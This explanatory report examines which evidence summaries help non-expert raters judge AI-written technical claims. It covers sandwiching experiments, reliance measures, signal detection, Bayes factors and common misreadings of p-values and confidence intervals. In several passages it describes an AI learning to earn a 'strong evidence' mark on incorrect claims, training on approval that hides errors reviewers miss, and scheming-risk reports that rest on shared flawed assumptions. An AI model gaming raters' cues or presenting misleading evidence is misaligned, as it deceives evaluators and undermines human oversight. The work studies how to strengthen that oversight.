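# What evidence summaries help non-expert evaluators judge AI-generated technical claims

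## What non-expert evaluators are asked to judge, and what they can be shown

A non-expert evaluator, or rater, judges claims without the training needed to check them directly. AI companies depend on raters to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During training, which relies partly on ratings, people compare or score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. People also rate the answers of finished models to measure how often they are false or harmful. An evidence summary is the information a rater sees beside a claim, and each item in it, such as a p-value, a citation or a confidence score, is a cue. Researchers in AI safety, psychology and human-computer interaction have studied which cues help raters tell correct claims from incorrect ones, and which only make claims more convincing.

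### Why people rate work they cannot check

People make judgements at every stage of alignment training, the part of training meant to make AI systems behave as people want. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe these judgements, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems and supervising systems in use. They name five bottlenecks in this supervision. One is "expertise-limited verification", which non-expert evaluators face when a model writes code whose behaviour they cannot predict or bases a claim on literature they have never read.

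Bad ratings do lasting damage because models learn from them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once a model's abilities exceed the rater's ability to evaluate them, unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this concern to AI-written research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. The concern is greatest for "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, when human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and smallest for "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. They did not measure this effect, but their argument gives a reason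 to expect a rater's unaided sense of what looks right to become less useful as models improve.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest checking a large number of outputs. Proposed methods include a debate between two models in front of a human judge, and AI assistants that point out flaws to the rater. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so most of the evidence about them comes from experiments.

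The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, describes the problem in *Cognitive Science*, an undated page of its research agenda. The page assumes a model that knows more about the task than its raters do. The model's outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it immediately. The raters state their preferences, with or without their level of confidence, and may have help from other AI systems, which also know less than the model. Their judgements then shape the model. AISI asks how this process can still produce a model with good outputs, given the raters' limitations.

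People can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features of a message, such as its tone, confidence or crispness, without being experts themselves, because knowing a subject usually changes how a person talks about it. One of AISI's sub-questions is whether similar signals exist for AI models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Language models imitate the way experts write, with citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and they state fabrications as fluently as facts, so users can mistake polish for reliability.

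### Sandwiching: experiments with a known right answer

This is hard to study experimentally because if nobody can check the model's answers, nobody can score the raters either. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a solution that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and at the end the experts judge how well they did.

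Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first small version at the AI company Anthropic. They simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects from a test called MMLU. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes, which was not enough time to read the whole story. On the exam questions, participants alone got 57% right, the best version of the model alone got 66%, and participants chatting with the model got 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

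These gains were measured on four participants per task, after the researchers dropped one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer would. They were overconfident as well. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and they sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible.

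In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging result. Assisted participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. People may talk longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the model when you don't. That strategy raises the pair's score without the person evaluating the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, chosen so that outside knowledge would help little. Participants began at 55% correct and reached 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it every time. A harder test of a cue than whether it makes raters more accurate than they were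 alone is therefore whether it makes them more accurate than they would be by always copying the model.

Sandwiching remains in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who cannot fully specify or check a piece of software, and an expert who took no part in making it evaluates the result. Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and these are getting harder to find. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in areas such as competition mathematics and coding. Researchers can instead handicap the non-experts, as the five-minute limit did.

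### One claim and the cues that could accompany it

Suppose an AI research agent reports that a new training method makes a language model give fewer false answers. The agent tested two versions of the model on 500 questions each. The version with ordinary training gave 100 false answers (20%), and the version trained with the new method gave 75 (15%). A rater who has never trained a model must decide whether the method reduces false answers.

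The example is invented, but AI agents already do work like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, scored with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper cautions that such scores are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Results on the 500 questions are likewise only a proxy for what is claimed, so no statistic computed from those questions can establish the claim.

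Four possible cues express statistical strength, meaning how strongly the data support the result.

The effect size is the size of the difference, here 5 percentage points. The agent could also describe the result as 25% fewer false answers, which is equally true and sounds larger. Neither figure shows whether luck could account for the gap. With only 20 questions per version, the same gap would be one false answer, four against three.

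The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the new method changed nothing. Here it is about .037, or 1 in 27, which is below the conventional .05 threshold for calling a result "statistically significant". Readers often mistake it for the probability that the method does not work.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Readers tend to misread this as a 95% chance that the one interval in front of them contains it. Here the interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 points, so the method might do almost nothing, or it might nearly halve the rate of false answers.

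The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data:

Bayes factor = P(data, if the methods differ) ÷ P(data, if they do not differ)

A Bayes factor of 15 means that the data are 15 times more likely if the methods differ. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual verbal guidelines, under which values from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. Calculating the factor requires someone to specify which differences to expect if the methods differ, and Dablander and colleagues compare two standard ways to do this. The more popular one can treat every pair of false-answer rates as equally likely beforehand. In the example, it gives a Bayes factor of about 0.5, so the data are twice as likely if the method does nothing. The factor is this low because much of the probability was assigned to huge gaps, such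 as 10% against 70%, which did not appear. The other choice, which Dablander and colleagues recommend as the default, assumes that the two rates are likely to be closer together and gives about 1.35 in favour of a difference.

So the same 1,000 answers yield a "significant" p-value and a Bayes factor close to 1. Such mismatches occur elsewhere too. When *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) plotted 39 published comparisons of two proportions, the p-values showed no clear relationship to the Bayes factors, although combining a p-value with the sample size gave a good approximation of the Bayes factor. A rater who sees only the p-value could form quite a different impression from one who sees only the Bayes factor.

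The remaining cues are not statistics about the experiment.

- A source-quality label states how reliable the origin or method of the evidence is, for example "preprint" or "low-quality evidence". The example might carry "AI-written report, no independent replication". The label describes the kind of source, and a weak kind of source can still be right.
- Quoted evidence consists of passages taken word for word from sources, without the AI's interpretation. Here it could be the lines of the test record that give 100 and 75 false answers, or the paragraph on how the agent chose its questions. The rater can compare the claim with the passage, but someone, often the AI, has picked the passage.
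- An explanation is the AI's own account of why the claim holds, such as "the new method rewards the model for admitting ignorance, so it guesses less". It can be wrong even when the claim is right, and the reverse.
- A confidence score is a number or phrase for how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, say "90% confident". It is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers that carry it prove correct. It cannot be worked out from the p-value, which describes how surprising the data would be if the method had no effect.
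- A verdict is the AI's own judgement that the claim is right or wrong: "supported". Of all the cues it asks least of the rater, who can simply copy it.

Experimenters can show these cues separately. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and rates each claim. It attempts 50 runs, and its confidence score is the share of valid runs that agree with the most common rating. Each step produces its own output, so the researchers could show some raters only the search results and quotations, and show others the reasoning, rating and confidence as well.

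### Relying on the AI, trusting it and being right

A cue can lead a rater to rely on the AI too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, more often than the rater would have erred alone. For example, the word "supported" might persuade a doubtful rater to accept the claim about the new training method when the method does nothing. Under-reliance means failing to use the AI's help when it is right, as when the method works but the rater dismisses the AI's sound evidence out of a general suspicion of machines.

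Studies count these errors differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each used in ten of them. Under the older one, any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance. The newer one is based on whether people change their answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, over-reliance means switching from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one.

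The choice can reverse a conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. People who were directly shown the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not, which is over-reliance by the older convention. Yet on the 76 questions that the AI got wrong, they scored 5.3 points higher than people without help, a difference within the range of chance. On average, then, the wrong advice did not lower their score on these questions.

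Both errors concern behaviour, but trust, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to do well. A person can trust a system and still check its work, or distrust it and follow it anyway to save time. Experimenters often use questionnaires about trust, usefulness or satisfaction because they are easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis included subjective measures. Such questionnaires are a poor substitute for counting right and wrong judgements. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425, about 18% of the variation). People who used the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported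 relying on it more. A designer who chose cues by satisfaction or trust scores might well drop the ones that raters use for checking.

Even a behavioural score can rise because of persuasion, a shift towards the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice and found that they raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people more likely to follow the advice by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their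 average score, even a cue that carries no information about which answers are wrong.

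## When a piece of information can make a rater more accurate

A cue can help a rater only if it appears at different rates beside correct and incorrect claims. If it appears equally often beside both, it may make claims feel more or less convincing, but it can't help raters tell which are correct. How much an informative cue helps depends on what share of the claims are correct and how the rater uses the cue.

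### What a cue is worth

Suppose that 60 of every 100 claims an AI makes are correct, and that some claims are marked "strong evidence". The mark appears on 80% of the correct claims (48 of them) and 30% of the incorrect ones (12). Without the mark, a rater who has no other information does best by accepting every claim, and is right 60% of the time. A rater who accepts only the marked claims correctly accepts 48 and correctly rejects 28, for an accuracy of 76%.

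Bayes' rule gives the probability that a marked claim is correct. It is simplest in odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(cue, if the claim is correct) ÷ P(cue, if the claim is incorrect)

Before the rater checks for the mark, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The mark has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 30, about 2.67, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 70, which lowers the probability from 60% to 30%.

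An informative cue can be useless to a rater who can only accept or reject claims. If 80 of the 100 claims were correct, an unmarked claim would have a 53% chance of being correct, so accepting it would still be the better choice. Accepting only the marked claims would give 78% accuracy, against 80% for accepting everything. The mark would still help a rater who had to state the probability that a claim is correct.

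Now suppose developers reward the AI for earning the mark, and the AI learns to earn it on 90% of its correct claims and 80% of its incorrect ones.

| | Original mark | After the AI learns to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims with the mark | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Incorrect claims with the mark | 12 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Likelihood ratio of the mark | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| Probability that a marked claim is correct | 80% | 63% |
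| Accuracy from following the mark | 76% | 62% |

Following the mark is now barely better than accepting everything. A rater who remembers the old rates still believes that a marked claim is 80% likely to be right. They also see the mark on 86 claims in 100, up from 60, and could easily mistake this for an improvement in the AI. To discover the change, someone would have to check marked claims against the truth, which a non-expert cannot do.

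Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have this kind of effect. The researchers add that AI agents may eventually devise their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure would carry over into all the research that optimises against it.

### Telling claims apart, or just saying yes more often

Signal detection theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones, from response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject claims. A single accuracy figure combines the two. Both are calculated from the hit rate H, the share of correct claims that the rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of incorrect claims that the rater accepts.

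discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell the claims apart. c is negative when the rater leans towards accepting claims and positive when the rater leans towards rejecting them. For a rater who always follows the "strong evidence" mark, d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.44 and c falls from −0.16 to −1.06 once the AI has learned to earn the mark.

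Two raters can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. Suppose half the claims are correct. One rater accepts 90% of the correct claims and 40% of the incorrect ones, and the other accepts 60% and 10%. Both are right 75% of the time and have a d′ of about 1.53, but the first accepts four times as many incorrect claims. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of AI assistance usually miss such differences because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show how much evidence people require before deciding.

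A rater is sometimes right to favor accepting or rejecting claims. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the response criterion as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, and 60% of claims are correct. The rater should then accept a claim only when the likelihood ratio is above 2. The original mark has a ratio of 2.67, so the rater should accept claims that carry it. The degraded mark has a ratio of only 1.13, so a rater who has that mark should reject every claim, marked or unmarked.

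The same measures apply to taking an AI's advice, where a hit is following correct advice and a false alarm is following incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used them on 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases if the AI was right and 20% if it was wrong.

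Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. This arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall. The researchers attribute the advised people's lower accuracy to both poor discrimination and too little reliance on the AI. But these average rates give almost the same discrimination (d′) for both arrangements, about 0.43 and 0.48, while c drops from 0.63 to −0.31. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to have come from siding with the AI more often, although better discrimination would also have helped the advised people.

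### Valid cues and the cues people use

Signal detection scores a rater's decisions but does not identify the cues behind them. To study those cues, psychologists use Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge must infer the truth from a set of imperfect cues. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that the model distinguishes a cue's validity, which is how strongly it is related to the truth, from its utilisation, which is how much weight the judge gives it. Judgements are less accurate when the weight given to a cue does not match its validity.

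Researchers express this in the lens model equation. Leaving out a term for anything the listed cues miss, it is:

correlation between judgements and truth = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

R<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues predict the truth when weighted in the best way, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the rater applies their own weights, and G is how well the rater's weights match the best ones. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.6, R<sub>s</sub> is 0.9 and G is 0.5, the rater's judgements correlate with the truth at only 0.27. Raising G to 1 would double that to 0.54 with no additional cues.

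G can be negative. *Represented but misread* (2026) analysed language models as judges, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Four post-trained models had G values between −.49 and −.61 when judging whether a person or an AI had written short chat messages, so they largely treated signs of human writing as signs of AI writing, and vice versa. When judging whether reviews were truthful, all the post-trained models favoured long, detailed ones, although length and detail had almost no validity (r = .03). They ignored the most valid cue, first-person pronouns (r = −.33). These judges were models, so the figures do not carry over to people, but a human rater could also mistake detail for honesty.

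Showing raters a valid cue may also not be enough to make them more accurate. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes a related theory, the Realistic Accuracy Model, in which a cue has to be relevant, available, detected and used. A p-value could be relevant and available but still not help a rater who does not know how to read it.

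### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

If q is the share of cases the AI gets right, a rater's accuracy A is

A = q × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

On yes-or-no questions, a rater who always copies the AI scores 100% on the questions the AI gets right and 0% on those it gets wrong, so the rater's accuracy, A, equals the AI's accuracy, q. Anything that pushes raters towards copying raises their accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second.

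Suppose an explanation raises raters' accuracy from 80% to 90% when the AI is right and lowers it from 50% to 30% when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, and the explanation looks helpful. If the AI is right only half the time, overall accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, even though raters react to the explanation in the same way.

Berger and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Compared with giving people the AI's advice, the arrangement with a second person was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed the same, it would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. Overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show what would happen on harder questions,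 where people most need help catching the AI's mistakes.

### Comparing raters with an ideal user

Whether 70% accuracy is poor or excellent depends on how accurate a rater could be with the available information. Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline, Ziyang Guo and their colleagues therefore compare real people with an ideal user, who knows how often each cue accompanies each outcome, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the answer with the best expected score. With the original "strong evidence" mark, the ideal user gets 76%, compared with 60% for accepting everything. A rater who gets 70% has therefore gained 10 of the 16 percentage points possible with the mark.

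*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists four places where a real person can lose accuracy. In the example, the rater might start from a wrong idea of how many claims are correct (prior loss), misread the mark (receiver loss), adjust too much or too little (updating loss), or think a claim is probably false and accept it anyway (optimisation loss). Researchers can blame people for these losses only if those people had enough information to find the best answer. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that concluded people had judged badly, only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. A rater who does not know how often an AI is right cannot know how much to rely on it, so some reported "biases" may be reasonable guesses about facts the experimenters left out.

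Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, set a lower and an upper limit for the scores of people advised by an AI. The lower limit is the score from always following whichever is more accurate overall, the AI or the unaided person. The upper limit is the score of an ideal user who chooses between the two answers case by case. Guo and colleagues then divide any shortfall from the upper limit into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

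They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all the loss was discrimination loss, so people needed help spotting which of the AI's answers were wrong, and warning them to trust it less would have done little good.

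In a fake-review experiment by Lai and Tan, by contrast, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Even the ideal user gained almost nothing by sometimes choosing the human answer over the AI's, so the experiment could hardly show whether a cue helps people do better than the AI.

Researchers can also use the ideal user to estimate how much a cue could help before they run an experiment. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), a display showing only an average gave an ideal user the same expected payoff as no display (−7.96), while the best display raised it to −5.69. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove more generally, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, that an explanation computed entirely from an AI's input and answer adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only by making that information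 easier to use. The proof does not cover a quotation from a source the rater has not seen, since that is new information.

Real people often fall well short of the ideal, and they sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to the information. In Lai and Tan's data, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is fake, so it most likely raised accuracy by making people follow a very accurate AI more often.

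### Several cues from one AI

Raters usually see more than one cue. Suppose a claim carries the original "strong evidence" mark and also a high confidence score, which, like the mark, appears on 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. A rater who multiplies the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gets 1.5 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 10.7 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. This is right only if the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that among correct claims, and separately among incorrect ones, the presence of one cue does not make the other more likely. If the AI gives a high score exactly when it awards the mark, the score adds no information and the probability is still 80%.

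Cues from one AI are unlikely to be independent. A model that has misread a source may write a mistaken explanation, select quotations that fit it, and report high confidence in the result. Even if 45 of 50 separate runs of a model agree about a claim, their results are not independent, because every run shares the same training and many of the same blind spots. The rate of agreement can still be a useful cue, but finding out how useful requires comparing it with known answers.

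Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for whole bodies of research. They imagine ten papers by one AI agent, each giving evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, the real risk is much higher, even if no paper contains an error of its own. Human review does not necessarily remove this dependence, because reviewers share biases too.

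Using separate judges has limited benefit because some questions mislead everybody. This is probably why the second person in Berger and colleagues' study so often sided with the AI when it was wrong.

The value of a further cue depends on what it adds to the information a rater already uses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's. People saw six features of each house, two of which the researchers had disguised to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%. The AI with the extra information reduced people's errors slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points against 6.0. The gap widened, to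 6.9 points against 5.3, when an explanation highlighted where the AI's prediction added something to human guesses.

Raters may not use information that could help them a great deal. In data on people judging whether videos were deepfakes, Guo and colleagues estimated that the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the total value of the available information, while the judgements of people who had seen those predictions captured only about 30%.

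### Anchoring and reasonable updating

Anchoring happens when a value or verdict seen first pulls later judgements towards it. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* quotes a standard definition for numbers, "the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard". Moving towards an AI's advice does not necessarily show bias, because a sensible rater should also do so if the AI is often right.

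*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayes' rule to distinguish ideal use of an AI's output from anchoring on it. The paper raises the likelihood ratio of the output to a power, β, which is 1 for an ideal user and above 1 for an anchored user, who gives the output too much weight. With the original mark, a β of 2 takes the rater to 91% instead of 80%, the same result as counting the mark twice.

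Experiments often use a simpler measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts' final answers gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one. With exactly equal weight, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 30%. Rosbach and colleagues took the near-equal weighting as confirmation of anchoring, but they also note that a weight of 50% is generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 30%. The experts also became more accurate with the AI's help. Wrong advice overturned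 a correct first judgement about 7% of the time, but even an ideal user will sometimes make a mistake by following advice that is usually right.

A cleaner test uses a number that carries no information. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* describes the classic version, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people compare the share of African countries in the United Nations with a number from a wheel of fortune and then estimate the share. People gave higher estimates after a high number than after a low one. A similar test for raters would show them a confidence score, tell them a computer had drawn it at random, and measure how far their judgments moved towards it.

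Experimenters can also present the same information in a different order, as experiments that delay the AI's verdict do. An ideal user would reach the same conclusion whether the verdict came before or after the evidence, so a consistent difference suggests anchoring. Experimenters can also tell raters what share of claims are correct and how often the cue appears with correct and incorrect claims, then compare the raters' answers with those given by Bayes' rule. This shows whether raters changed their estimates too much, although a rater could also get the wrong answer because of bad arithmetic rather than anchoring.

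If raters give their own answer before they see the AI's, researchers can measure how far they move, but the raters may anchor on their own answer instead. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people tend to give their own estimate too much weight and advice too little, and one proposed reason is this kind of anchoring.

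## How readers interpret p-values, confidence intervals and error bars

People often misread p-values and confidence intervals, even when they use them at work. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies from 1963 to 2024, with more than 15,000 participants in total. Misunderstandings were common in every group, including students, doctors, pharmacists, researchers and teachers of statistics.

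The review excluded studies of laypeople, so it does not directly describe most raters. Some of its participants still resemble raters, since a doctor who judges a claim about machine learning is also a non-expert. Laypeople may make different mistakes from these participants rather than do worse. For example, someone who has never taken a statistics course has not learned to treat .05 as a dividing line. Researchers have tested laypeople directly in experiments with charts, where they made a mistake similar to one that experts made with similar charts.

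### Common misreadings of p-values

Many of the studies use a questionnaire that Michael Oakes published in 1986. It describes an experiment with a p-value of .01 and lists six false conclusions. One is that you now know the probability of the null hypothesis (that the treatment makes no difference). Oakes gave the questionnaire to 70 academic psychologists, and for three of the conclusions, between 60% and 86% answered "true". In a later study with the same questions, 80% of methodology instructors, 90% of research psychologists and all of the psychology students accepted at least one of the false conclusions.

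One of the most common mistakes is the inverse probability fallacy, reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A rater who makes this mistake would take the p-value of .037 in the AI agent's report to mean that there is only a 3.7% chance that the new training method does nothing. Training in statistics does not reliably prevent this mistake. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it shows how probable the hypothesis is.

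The replication fallacy is the belief that a low p-value means a repeat of the experiment would probably succeed too. If the method's true benefit is exactly the 5 points the agent observed, a repeat with new questions has only about a 55% chance of giving a p-value below .05. A reader who commits the fallacy would take a p-value of .037 to mean that this chance is 96.3%.

Researchers also underestimate how much p-values vary when an experiment is repeated. *Subjective p Intervals* (2012) asked 360 researchers who had published in leading psychology, medicine and statistics journals for a range with an 80% chance of containing the p-value from a repeat experiment. If the first p-value was .02, the correct range is .0003 to .30. The researchers' ranges were too narrow, with only a 40% to 50% chance of containing the new value. Only 7% of the people who received the survey replied, so the exact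 figures may not be representative.

People also confuse statistical significance with importance. About a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that a statistically significant result is always clinically important. Among 472 Spanish academic psychologists, 30% of those who could name an effect-size statistic made this kind of mistake, compared with 54% of those who could not. A large enough test will make almost any difference significant. If the agent had used 100,000 questions per version, a fall in false answers from 20% to 19.6% would have had a p-value of about .025, lower than in the real report.

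The error rates are not exact because some of the questionnaires contained errors. One asked what a p-value means and offered three definitions, none of them correct. Lytsy and colleagues did not pool the results because the questions and participants differed so much. They also found that people's confidence was often a poor guide to their accuracy, and in some studies the more confident people made more errors. Asking raters whether they understand p-values is therefore unlikely to identify the ones who do.

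### How much a p-value of .037 can support a claim

A p-value does limit how strongly the data can support an effect. If the new method did nothing, every p-value from 0 to 1 would be equally likely, so the probability density would be 1 everywhere. If the method worked, small p-values would be more likely than large ones. A simple family of curves describes this:

density of p, if the methods differ = ξ × p<sup>ξ − 1</sup>, with ξ between 0 and 1

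The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values crowd towards zero. Since the density is 1 if the methods do not differ, the formula also gives the Bayes factor for whatever p-value turns up. The Bayes factor is highest when ξ = −1 ÷ ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting that value back into the formula gives

highest Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

for any p-value below about .37. When p is .037, ln p is −3.30, so the highest Bayes factor is 1 ÷ (2.718 × .037 × 3.30), or about 3.

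The result favors a difference over no difference by at most about 3 to 1. A rater who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to at most 75%, and one who gave it a 20% chance should raise that to at most 43%. A rater who commits the inverse probability fallacy ends up at 96% in both cases.

| p-value | Highest Bayes factor | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 20% | Probability under the inverse probability fallacy |
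|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% | 95% |
| .037 | 3.0 | 75% | 43% | 96.3% |
| .01 | 8.0 | 89% | 67% | 99% |
| .005 | 13.9 | 93% | 78% | 99.5% |
| .001 | 53 | 98% | 93% | 99.9% |

The misreading matters most for p-values just below .05 and for claims that were unlikely to begin with. It makes almost no difference when a plausible claim has a p-value of .001.

The limit favours the claim because it uses the value of ξ that best fits the result. The two standard Bayes factors for this example, 0.5 and 1.35, would take a rater from even odds to only 33% and 57%. A sufficiently specific prediction can exceed the limit. If someone had predicted a fall of exactly 5 points, the data would favour that prediction over no difference by almost 9 to 1, which takes even odds to 90%. The agent made no such prediction, and even 90% is well below 96%.

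By the same formula, a p-value of .049 supports an effect by at most 2.49 to 1 and a p-value of .051 by at most 2.42 to 1, so the maximum support barely changes at the .05 threshold. Yet readers often treat the two results as opposites. In two studies by McShane and colleagues, published researchers drew different conclusions from the same observed difference depending on whether its p-value fell below the threshold. They did so even when asked only which group had done better in the sample. Lytsy and colleagues think some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the scenario implied a randomised experiment and a p-value is relevant to whether the treatment caused the difference.

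### Six false statements about a confidence interval

Many statisticians recommend confidence intervals because they show the size of an effect as well as its uncertainty. They summarise data, unlike the intervals that an AI might attach to its own advice to show how sure it is. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues published the best-known test of how people read them in 2014. A fictitious professor reports that the 95% confidence interval for a mean runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and participants mark six statements as true or false:

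1. The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0.
2. The true mean has less than a 5% probability of being exactly 0.
3. The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is probably wrong.
4. The true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4.
5. We can be 95% confident that it lies there.
6. If we kept repeating the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of the repeats.

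Hoekstra and colleagues asked more than 560 Dutch students and researchers to judge six statements about a 95% confidence interval. According to the paper, none of the statements follows from the interval, because the 95% describes the method that produces such intervals, not any particular one. Only about 2% of participants rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference (r = .04).

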